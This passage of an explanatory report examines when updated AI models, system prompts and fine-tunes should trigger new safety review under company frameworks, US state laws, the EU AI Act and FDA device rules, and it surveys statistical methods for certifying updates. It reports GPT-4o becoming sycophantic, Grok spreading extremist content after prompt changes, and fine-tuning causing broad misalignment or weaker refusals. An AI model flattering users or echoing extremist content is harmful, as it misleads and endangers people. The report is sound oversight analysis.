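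OpenAI also admitted that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Tests can therefore become inadequate when people start using a model differently, even if the developer changes nothing.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

OpenAI used a system prompt as an emergency fix because it can change a prompt within hours. Three incidents in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, show that this speed also makes prompts risky.

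In February, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone at the company to confirm it, and that xAI had removed it after people pointed it out. He did not make clear whether the employee had skipped a required review or xAI had no review for such a change.

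In May xAI did have a code review process for prompt changes, but the company said someone circumvented it. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, that person altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The next day xAI stated that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publication of Grok's prompts.

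Late on 7 July, xAI updated code in part of the system that prepares material for the Grok account. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. In its apology on 12 July, xAI said that the language model was not the cause and that the update had unexpectedly restored old instructions, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok's replies to extremist posts could also be extremist.

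xAI did not report that anybody had evaded a review in July. Its explanation suggests that what it lacked was an adequate test of the whole system. Someone who read only the new code would have had to know which instructions it would load, and someone who tested only the language model would have found nothing wrong. A trial of the complete Grok account on a few hundred hostile posts might well have exposed the fault, because the old instructions affected every reply.

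A company that classified updates by whether they changed the model's weights would have treated the updates involved in all three incidents as minor, though exemptions did not clearly cause any of the incidents.

### When developers reassess an updated model

Large AI developers also publish safety frameworks for much more severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under these frameworks, a developer assesses a new model thoroughly and then needs a rule for deciding which later versions to review.

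OpenAI's rule applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. Examples include "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" (a distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one). Another example is a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if that means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

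The word "unexpectedly" causes the usual problem with screening, because the developer has to test an update to discover an increase it did not expect. OpenAI partly addresses this with automated tests quick enough for frequent releases, backed by occasional deeper studies. But a footnote exempts versions that the company fine-tunes, distils or compresses from a model that was below the level it calls High. These "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

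This exemption covers fewer important models than it used to. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI thought its forthcoming Astra model might have reached Critical, the level above High, for cyberattacks. Updates to such a model do not qualify for the exemption in the footnote.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. It also requires stronger evidence than before that a model behaves as intended. A retrained model would presumably go through these stages again, but giving a publicly released model a new system prompt would not move it to a new stage.

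Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) requires a full assessment of a later version of a model if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that this could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. After a round of further training, staff screen the model with a quicker check that considers its origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general tests. They may add short versions of the tests for dangerous abilities.

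Google compares each new version with the last one that received a full assessment, rather than the last one it released, so small gains add up until they are large enough to need a new assessment.

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also uses a fixed baseline in one of its triggers for a new preparedness report, which describes a model's risks and safeguards. Meta publishes a new report for a "significant update" if the computing power used has grown substantially since the last version with a report, or if the model has crossed a risk threshold. It also publishes one for "significant changes that materially increase capabilities in preparedness-relevant domains", which are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI.

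Meta's examples of such changes include new tools, the ability to run code, and software that lets a model carry out long tasks by itself, so they cover changes that don't alter the model's weights. Meta also assesses a version before an A/B test if it is reasonably likely to be more capable in these areas than earlier ones. This matters because even a test on 1 per cent of a billion users would reach 10 million people.

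Anthropic relies more on scheduled reviews. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, introduced Risk Reports. The company publishes one every three to six months, covering all the models it offers to the public at the time. A report can therefore include a small update even if no screener thought it significant. But unless something else triggers a review, an update released the day after a report could wait up to six months for the next one.

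Updates between reports cover changes that cannot wait for the next one. Version 3.3 of 26 May, the latest that Anthropic (2026) lists, "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models". The changes listed since version 3.0 do not include a new interval for the reports.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment when a model became notably more capable, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The period was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic extended it after finishing one set of tests three days late. Anthropic argued that rushed tests were of lower quality. Reviewing every change with a fixed number of staff involves the same trade-off between the frequency and quality of reviews.

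The frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Meta mainly screen updates for increases in what a model can do. The GPT-4o update changed how the model tended to behave, making it more flattering, and would probably not have triggered a review under any of them. That is defensible for frameworks meant to prevent catastrophes, since a model's flattery does not help anyone build a weapon. But an update can also weaken a model's refusals without making it more capable, as experiments on fine-tuning have found. If the developer relied on those refusals when it judged the risk acceptable, that judgement no longer holds.

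Under Google's rule, weaker refusals alone would not lead to a full reassessment, because an update has to meet both conditions. Google does plan to look for changes that invalidate its assessment of the safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards again if there is reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Both companies could catch weaker refusals this way, but they would first need to find evidence of them.

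### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new covered model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

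California's law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The US nuclear rule similarly leaves licensees to judge whether an increase in risk is more than "minimal". If it is, the licensee has to wait for permission, whereas an AI developer in California can publish its report and release the model on the same day. The developer therefore has less reason to avoid calling a modification substantial, though a report still takes work and gives critics something to examine.

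OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 28 May, is its published framework under SB 53. For each model the framework covers, the company records why the remaining risk is acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Recording these conditions is useful for screening later changes. If a chemical plant's reviewers had written that their approval depended on the outlet valve taking at least 10 seconds to shut, a technician with a faster solenoid would have had a specific figure to check.

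New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act largely follows California's wording, including the duty to publish a report on a substantially modified model. A developer can therefore expect to use much the same screening rule in both states.

### The European Union's separate rules for systems and models

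The EU's AI Act distinguishes an AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, from a general-purpose model, which many systems can use. Its definition of substantial modification applies to systems. The Act imposes the strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include recruitment tools. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets legal requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight.

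Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) quote the act's definition of a substantial modification in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. A change made after a system goes on the market qualifies if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider then has to assess the system again. The act gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance, so the definition does not depend on whether anyone retrained the model.

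A provider does not have to repeat the assessment for a change that it described in advance and assessed at the start. Medical-device makers also use this approach. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

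The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The definition of substantial modification does not fit these models well, because they have no single intended purpose. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission instead treats a model as the same model when its own developer trains it further. The Commission treats another company that modifies the model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That company's duties then cover only the modification.

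Very few fine-tunes come near this limit. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the limit is 10²⁵. A customer fine-tunes it on 5,000 conversations of 600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), or 3 × 10⁶ tokens in total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the fine-tune takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than one five-millionth of the limit. Yet about as many examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

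The threshold is still useful for deciding who should document a model, since a company that fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples knows little about how the original developer trained it. But the threshold is a poor guide to whether the modified model needs testing.

For the most capable models, the EU also has a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act. Signatories update their report on a model if something materially undermines their justification for accepting its risks. The code's examples include material changes in a model's capabilities, its propensities and the tools it can use. Google's rule for a full reassessment uses nearly the same phrase about undermining the justification, but applies it only to increases in capability.

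### The proposal to measure changes in behaviour

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned Pacchiardi and colleagues to study how regulators could tell when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one. Their report is outside expert advice, not Commission policy. They propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed, or estimating this from how the developer modified it.

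The measure they prefer uses capability profiles. Testers give the original and the modified model questions of graded difficulty and work out how high a level each can handle in four broad areas of ability. They then add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

*d* = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + |*a*₃ − *b*₃| + |*a*₄ − *b*₄|

Here *a* stands for the original model's levels and *b* for the modified model's. If the levels change from 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 4.2 to 4.0, 3.4, 3.6 and 4.2, the distance is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. A regulator would set a limit on the distance, and a model that exceeded it would either count as new or meet one of several conditions for counting as new.

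Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it accumulates. Suppose one update raises the first ability by 0.6 and the next raises the second by 0.6. The sum reaches 1.2 while the largest difference stays at 0.6, so only the sum would exceed a limit of 1.0. The regulator would still have to compare each version with the original, because each update changes the previous version by only 0.6.

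The other direct measure compares the two models' answers question by question. Two models can have the same capability profile and still get different questions right, as the research on regressions has found. The measure is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probability agreement, and corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

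A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, but a simpler version uses only their final answers.

In the earlier example of an update from 90 to 92 per cent accuracy, the old and new models both correctly answered the same 850 of 1,000 questions. To apply the simpler version of the score, suppose each question had four options and the models chose the same wrong answer on 15 of the 30 questions they both got wrong. The observed agreement is then 0.865. For independent models with the same accuracies, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.92 for shared right answers plus 0.1 × 0.08 × ⅓ for shared wrong ones, or about 0.831. The score is (0.865 − 0.831) / (1 − 0.831), or about 0.20, which is low because the two models agree only slightly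 more often than independent models would.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider capability profiles more suitable for regulators because general-purpose models handle many kinds of tasks, and because a question-by-question score depends heavily on the choice of questions. Their preference is reasonable for deciding whether a model is legally new, but capability profiles have a serious weakness for safety review, since a model can become sycophantic or start to deceive people while its abilities stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding a profile of propensities, but leave the details for later work.

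Testing every modification this way would be moderately burdensome, so they also consider quicker estimates based on the cost of the modification, the computing power, the amount and variety of data, or the number of weights changed. None of these has a known relation to behaviour. They therefore recommend experiments in which researchers apply one method, such as compression, at several strengths to several models, and measure how much each model's profile changes. If the strength of the method predicts the change well, a regulator could set a limit on strength instead of testing every model.

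They also warn that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one, so the same amount of computing power could have very different effects depending on what it is used for. The method could make comparisons between models more consistent, but they do not propose a value for any limit on acceptable change because they regard that as a choice for policymakers.

### One prompt change and one fine-tune under each rule

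Suppose a large developer runs a chatbot on its own frontier model. On Monday it adds one line to the system prompt, telling the model to match the user's mood and support their plans. On Friday it releases a version fine-tuned on 5,000 conversations that users rated highly. Neither change affects the model's scores on ability tests, but both make it more likely to agree with a bad idea. The table below shows the probable result under each rule. For the EU's high-risk rule, the example is instead another company making the same two changes to a recruitment tool built on the model.

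| Rule | New line in the prompt | Fine-tune on 5,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No reassessment unless the earlier reports no longer apply | Ordinarily none if the original model was below High |
| Google's framework | No set trigger, since there is no further training | A quick capability check, but no full assessment |
| Meta's framework | No new report | No new report |
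| Anthropic's policy | No separate assessment unless an off-cycle update applies | Next Risk Report covers the new version, if it is still on offer |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Almost certainly no new report | Depends on the developer's own definition, but probably none |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Same model | Same model |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, once they apply | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected |
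| Pacchiardi and colleagues' proposal | Does not count as modifying the model | Capability distance near zero, though the answers may differ |

Almost none of these rules would lead to a full assessment of either change, though OpenAI might still check both changes itself. Since the GPT-4o episode, the company has promised to approve a model's behaviour at every launch, and its sycophancy tests might catch Friday's version. Whether they would catch Monday's prompt change depends on whether the company counts it as a launch.

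Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude prompts because a prompt changes the model's input, not the model. They also exclude a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. This distinction makes sense for deciding who is responsible for a model, but it leaves out some likely causes of harm. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and the Grok incidents did not involve retraining.

The EU's high-risk rule would judge both changes by the same test, because it applies to the whole system and depends on a change's effect. In the recruitment tool, a line about supporting people's plans might make the model agree with a manager's first impression of a candidate. If this made the tool's rankings less accurate or weakened human oversight, the company would have to assess the tool again, even though it had changed only one sentence.

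The company would judge for itself whether the effect mattered, and for recruitment tools it would normally carry out the new assessment too. But it would first have to notice the effect. A simple precaution would be to run the same few hundred applications through the tool before and after every change, including changes to the prompt, and to check every application whose ranking changed.

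## Approving a range of future changes in advance

Reviewers can also examine a limited range of future changes once, in advance, and set a test that each change must pass. A pilot-plant team does this when it lets technicians fit any approved solenoid, provided the valve then closes within set times. In the United States, a medical device maker can use a predetermined change control plan, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises together with the device. The EU AI Act similarly allows changes that the provider assessed at the start.

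### Changes that a device maker approves itself

Device makers can already approve smaller changes themselves, with or without a plan. When a maker alters a device it already sells, it has to decide whether the change needs a new marketing submission, an application for FDA to review the altered device. According to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, a submission is needed if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If the maker concludes that none is needed, it records the change and its analysis in its quality system (the procedures and files it uses to control design and manufacture) and can release the altered device.

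Suppose a company sells software that marks suspicious moles on photographs of skin, and the company changes the marks from red to yellow. An engineer records that the colour does not affect which moles the software finds, and the company releases the update. The engineer may have overlooked that yellow is harder to see on pale skin, but nobody at the FDA has to read the record before clinics start using the new version.

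The device company at least has a record of every change of this sort, so an auditor there could pull them all out and check the reasoning. OSHA's rule on managing change requires no such record for a replacement in kind.

### The three parts of a plan

The current edition of the guidance for devices that use AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts:

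- In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach.
- In the modification protocol, it sets out how it will manage the data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, and fixes the pass mark for each test.
- In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol will keep the risks down.

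FDA illustrates this with an imaging system sold with an imaging drug. The system's software highlights possible cancers for a doctor to examine. The maker proposes, in the description of modifications, to retrain the model to detect lesions faster, which it may do only if sensitivity (the share of real lesions the software highlights) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it does not highlight) stay above set levels. The protocol would cover which images the maker may use and how it will measure sensitivity and specificity. The impact assessment might discuss the risk that a faster model misses small lesions.

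The maker later retrains the model as planned. The new version processes images 20 per cent faster, and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original device's. The maker can release it without a submission and record the change internally. If the maker then wants a version for use with a different dose of the drug, that version needs a submission, because the plan does not mention doses and the change could significantly affect safety.

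Retraining for speed is exempt under the plan only if sensitivity stays at or above the set level. If sensitivity had fallen below that level, the update would have been outside the plan, and the maker would probably have needed a submission. An exemption list, by contrast, exempts any job it names.

The test needs enough cases to show whether a new version meets the pass mark. If the plan requires 90 per cent sensitivity and the new version finds 92 of 100 lesions, it appears to pass, but with so few lesions its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent. Reviewers who approve a pass mark without asking about the number of cases may therefore allow versions that fall short of it.

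FDA also keeps the baseline for comparison fixed. The maker compares each planned version with the device as it was before any of the changes. If a maker seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an older one that has a plan, the comparison must use the older device as it was before any changes made under that plan. The impact assessment should also cover how each change affects the others, which reviewers of single changes tend to miss.

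Plans may include automatic updates and updates that differ from one hospital to another, but FDA advises makers to include only a few specific changes that they can test. The device must keep its intended use. Changing the plan will generally require a new submission.

### What plans leave to the maker, and how few devices have them

A plan contains only changes that would otherwise need a submission, so it would not include the yellow marks, and the engineer still has to judge whether they are safe. But a plan may make that judgement more honest. A company that admits a retrained model is a significant change normally has to wait for FDA. If a plan covers the change, the company can release the model soon after it passes the tests, so it has less to gain from calling the change minor.

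Few makers have used this option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Patryk Dabek and others. They identified 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan. FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024, so makers had at most a draft to work from for nearly two of the three years.

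The plans also varied in completeness. Of the 43, 90 per cent reported a list of modifications, 83 per cent a protocol, 74 per cent a way of notifying users and 72 per cent an impact assessment. Only 72 per cent reported all four. These figures come from FDA databases, so some plans may contain parts that their published descriptions leave out.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that the barriers are still unknown. Some makers may not intend to retrain their models. The count does not show how many updates makers released under the 43 plans, or whether those updates were safer than ones makers approved themselves.

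### Declaring where a model may change

The limits in FDA's example apply to averages, which can hide regressions. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a test to find where an update has changed a model's decisions.

Before training, the developer defines the inputs that the update is meant to affect, such as medical questions. Usama and Qadir call this region a declared change envelope. The developer publishes a hash of the definition, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text, so nobody can redraw the envelope later to fit the results. After training, the developer runs both versions on a random sample of real requests and looks at those outside the envelope. The leakage is the share on which the versions disagree:

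λ = P(the versions decide differently, given that the input is outside the envelope)

If the test succeeds, the developer can certify that λ is no higher than a chosen limit. The procedure has at most a 5 per cent chance of certifying an update whose λ exceeds that limit. Leakage, like any measure of disagreement, can be measured without knowing the right answers.

A limit on disagreement over all requests would work less well, because a useful update is supposed to change some decisions. If the envelope contains a share *m* of requests and the update changes a share *c* of the decisions inside it, total disagreement is *mc* + (1 − *m*)λ. In one of Usama and Qadir's updates, *m* was 8.9 per cent and *c* was 23.7 per cent. Even with no leakage (λ = 0), total disagreement would have been 2.1 per cent, so the intended changes alone would have put the update over a 1 per cent limit.

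The main test of leakage used a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from 11 subject areas. Training an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical exam questions changed the model's answers to 22.1 per cent of the medical questions and 9.9 per cent of the others. Average accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, which hid that 7.7 per cent of the non-medical answers had switched between right and wrong.

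Another update taught the model an invented company rule to file science and technology news under business. The model learned the rule well but also changed 21.8 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions. In the training examples, business was always option C, and science and technology was always option D. More than 80 per cent of the unrelated changes were switches to C, so the model had partly learned to favour the letter itself. Shuffling the options during training cut the share of unrelated answers that changed to 7.9 per cent. A reviewer who read the rule, or even the training articles, could easily have missed this problem.

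Leakage followed one quantity closely, which was how far an update moved the model's answer probabilities on inputs outside the envelope. Across 256 trained models the rank correlation was 0.94. Usama and Qadir therefore tried anchoring, which penalises the new version during training whenever its probabilities depart from the old version's on a sample of ordinary requests:

training loss = loss on the new task + β × departure from the old version

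The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, leakage fell from 9.9 to 3.3 per cent for the medical update and from 21.8 to 1.6 per cent for the news update. None of the ordinary adapters could meet even a 5 per cent limit. Six anchored adapters, covering medicine, law and news on two models, met it after 200 to 1,750 requests. However, anchoring reduced the Qwen model's gain on a larger set of medical questions from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2, and no version of a Mistral model met the limit reliably.

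These certificates cover multiple-choice answers and mostly carry over to short written answers to the same questions, but they do not extend to open conversation. When Usama and Qadir reran unchanged models on 2,000 chat prompts, grouping the prompts differently for processing, the substance changed in 21 per cent of Qwen's replies and 11 per cent of Llama's. Another language model judged whether the substance had changed, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. But if an unchanged model's replies differ this often between runs, nobody can certify that an update changed only a few per cent of them.

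### How many cases a guarantee needs

The simplest test of this kind fixes the number of cases in advance and passes the update only if no decision changes. If an update changes a share *p* of decisions, the chance that *n* random cases include none of the changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a bound of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

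which means 2,995 cases.

If a developer tested 50 updates this way and all of them were just over the limit, the chance of wrongly passing at least one would be about 92 per cent. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, the developer can divide it equally, allowing 0.1 per cent for each update. Each test then needs ln 0.001 / ln 0.999 ≈ 6,904.3, or 6,905 cases. That is only 2.3 times as many cases for one-fiftieth of the risk, but 50 fresh samples would still take 345,250 cases.

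The permitted changes also add up. If the first and last versions disagree on an input, at least one update in between must have changed the decision. Usama and Qadir use this to show that total drift outside all the envelopes is at most the sum of the drift permitted for each update, so 50 updates at 0.1 per cent each could change up to 5 per cent of decisions. The envelopes accumulate too, so twenty updates that each declare a different 5 per cent of requests would together cover every request.

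Adding the certificates for separate updates can greatly overstate the total drift, because later updates may change the same decisions again. After four anchored updates, Qwen's decisions outside all four envelopes had drifted by 4.3 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent after four ordinary updates. Adding the four anchored certificates gave a bound of 12.0 per cent, while comparing the last version directly with the original gave a bound of 5.2 per cent. The fixed baseline therefore produced a more useful guarantee as well as a safer comparison.

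A bound of 0.1 per cent is still mostly unachievable for language models. Rerunning the unchanged Qwen model changed about 0.7 per cent of its multiple-choice decisions, so a sample of 2,995 decisions would contain about 21 differences even without an update. The developer would first have to make the computation exactly repeatable. A simpler program that always gives the same answer to the same input does not have this problem.

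A developer also cannot keep adding cases to a fixed-size test until it passes. In a simulation of updates that leaked exactly 2 per cent, recalculating a standard 95 per cent bound after every five cases wrongly certified 33 per cent of the updates. Usama and Qadir's method allows for continuous checking. One version needs 172 cases to certify a 2 per cent limit when nothing changes, slightly more than the 149 needed for a fixed-size test.

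### Testing for regressions and false improvements

Leakage counts good and bad changes alike, whereas a no-regression test uses correct answers to check that the new version is no worse than the old one. Usama and Qadir summarise two recent methods. In the first, by Zhang and others, the developer tests each slice of the data, such as one subject or one group of patients, and falls back on the old version if the new one does not pass. The second, Balachandran's DISCERN, reduces the work by labelling only the inputs on which the versions disagree, since the new version cannot be worse where both give the same answer. In the earlier update from 90 to 92 per cent accuracy, the versions disagreed on at most 150 of 1,000 cases, so a tester would not need correct answers for the other 850.

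DISCERN can pass an update without any labels if there are few disagreements, so an update meant to change many decisions would still need labels. A tester who compared only average accuracy in each slice might well pass the medical adapter outside medicine, where the average went up.

In the preprint *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) calls an accepted update a false improvement if it does no better than the current model when tested on separate data. Developers often try many settings, keep the highest-scoring one and accept it if it beats the current model's score. If they try 173 equally good settings, the one with the best score will probably still look better by luck.

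BRIDGE is a rule for accepting or rejecting the chosen update. It divides 1,800 labelled cases into three parts, chooses a setting on two of them and scores it on the third, repeating this until each part has been the test once. It then redraws the pooled results 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies by chance. The developer accepts the update only if the gain exceeds 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least about 95 per cent of the redraws.

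On 11 datasets not used to design BRIDGE, accepting every apparent gain produced 19.1 per cent false improvements, compared with 1.1 per cent under BRIDGE. Most of the difference came from small gains. BRIDGE accepted none of the 459 updates that seemed to gain at most 0.01, whereas accepting every apparent gain let them all through, including 164 that were false improvements.

However, BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. Per 100 decisions, it accepted about 25 updates with a real gain above 0.005, while the simple rule accepted about 60. A more familiar method, which keeps back a third of the cases for a final test, had nearly the same share of false improvements as BRIDGE (1.3 per cent) but accepted only about 13 such updates. When Sunaryono tried each component of BRIDGE separately, requiring the gain to survive the redraws reduced false improvements to 7.0 per cent, while separating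 the choice from the test reduced them only to 10.8 per cent.

On 12 medical prediction tasks, 20.0 per cent of the updates that the simple rule accepted were false improvements, compared with none of the 1,199 that BRIDGE accepted. All of these false improvements came from two of the six data sources, and the difference was not significant when Sunaryono treated each source as one observation. The result also depends on the main measure of improvement, in which one correctly flagged patient counted as much as four avoided false alarms. The accepted updates raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, and a clinic that could not examine that many people might not consider this an improvement.

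Sunaryono also gives a formal guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 3.56 per cent of accepted updates are false improvements. The guarantee is based on 1,400 artificial tasks and applies only to tasks drawn at random from the same artificial population, so a hospital cannot use it to work out how likely its next update is to be a false improvement. The experiments used models for tabular data. An accepted update can still contain regressions.

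### Keeping the weights within a certified region

A developer can also set limits on a model's weights in advance and keep training within those limits. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a range for each weight such that every combination of weights within the ranges keeps average accuracy on the old task above a chosen minimum. If an update moves a weight outside its range, the program moves it back to the edge.

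For example, the earlier spam filter blocks emails at 5 points and gives 3 points each for "urgent" and "overdue" and 1 for "invoice". To protect genuine reminders about overdue invoices, the owner limits "overdue" to between 2.5 and 3.5 and "invoice" to between 0.5 and 1.4, so a reminder can score at most 4.9. When training on the scam about an urgent invoice raises "invoice" to 2, the program cuts it back to 1.4. The reminder still gets through, but so does the scam, which scores 4.4. To block it, the owner would have to let "urgent" rise to at least 3.6.

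For a real model, the program calculates the worst result that any permitted weights could give on each test case. It then allows for the limited number of cases. With *N* random cases and a risk β of being wrong, the true error rate is at most

worst measured error rate + √(ln(1/β) / 2*N*)

With 10,000 cases and a 5 per cent risk, the extra term is about 1.2 percentage points. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the developer uses for the update. This is an advantage over screening the training data, because data that looks harmless can make a model misbehave.

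Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on images and text. In the text experiments, they kept the language models fixed, trained only a small final layer to recognise hate speech, and then updated that layer on five other datasets. The updated classifiers kept a useful guaranteed minimum on the original data, sometimes with a slight loss on the new data. In the hardest test with handwritten digits, a small network had to learn new digits without forgetting the first ones. The basic method reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the new digits. Using a few examples of them to decide which weights to leave free raised this to 73 per cent.

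The calculation becomes too conservative in deep networks, because the ranges for early layers widen the possible results of every later layer. The program may then have to freeze the early layers almost completely. The method therefore suits a small classifier built on a fixed model better than retraining an entire large language model. It also protects only what the developer measures, so an updated model can meet a minimum average accuracy and still get worse on some inputs.

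| Method | What it bounds | Right answers needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared change envelope | Share of decisions that change outside the declared region | None | The test uses random requests from actual traffic |
| No-regression test | Loss of accuracy, overall or in each slice | For all test cases, or only for disagreements | The test data are independent of the update |
| BRIDGE | Share of accepted updates that bring no gain | For all cases | Tasks come at random from one population |
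| Certified region of weights | Minimum average performance on the old task | For all test cases | Test cases come at random from the old task |

### Shifting use, rare harms and reused tests

A certificate that is correct when the developer issues it can be useless a month later if the model starts receiving different requests. Suppose an update changes 40 per cent of a model's answers about children's doses but no other answers, and such questions make up 0.2 per cent of requests. The update changes 0.08 per cent of all answers, which is within a 0.1 per cent limit. Then a children's hospital starts using the model, and the share of these questions rises to 20 per cent. As a result, 8 per cent of all answers differ from the old version's, although nobody has changed the model again.

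Usama and Qadir show how much a guarantee can weaken when the mix of requests changes. If no kind of request outside the envelope becomes more than *w* times as common, the share of requests affected grows by at most a factor of *w*. Here *w* is 100, so a limit of 0.1 per cent becomes one of 10 per cent. The formula gives no limit for kinds of request that never occurred in the original traffic. FDA's condition that a device keep its intended use helps with this, but two hospitals can use a device for the same purpose on very different patients.

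Average leakage, like average accuracy, can hide severe damage to one group of cases. When Usama and Qadir trained Qwen to replace 400 facts with false ones, an anchored version had an average leakage of only 5.3 per cent, but it changed about 90 per cent of its answers to similar questions about things the update was not meant to affect. They recommend a separate certificate for every group that matters. Certifying the questions about children's doses would mean searching about 1.5 million random requests to find 2,995 of them. A developer could instead collect such questions deliberately, but would first have to establish through hazard analysis that they matter.

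Even without hidden groups, a system that handles a million requests a day would make 1,000 changed decisions a day at a rate of 0.1 per cent, and a reworded label and a fatal dose count equally under the certificate. To support a limit of one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million cases with no change, so it would also need hazard analysis for harms this rare.

Repeated testing also weakens a guarantee. If a team tries 20 versions that are all just over the limit, each on a fresh sample with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. If the team reuses the same cases and fixes the failures each time, a version can pass while still getting similar cases wrong. Sunaryono's medical result also needs some caution, because an earlier run on the same tasks, with a different measure, had failed one of its criteria. Sunaryono describes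 the later run as a re-test, not independent confirmation.

Usama and Qadir allow a team to reuse a test set if it divides the risk of error among all the sequences of accepted and rejected updates that could have led to the current version. With one candidate at each of 50 steps, there are up to 2⁵⁰ sequences. The no-change test would then need 41,545 cases, six times as many as with a fresh sample, but the same set could serve all 50 updates. The team may learn only whether each update passed. Once an engineer uses the failed cases to improve the next version, the team needs a new set.
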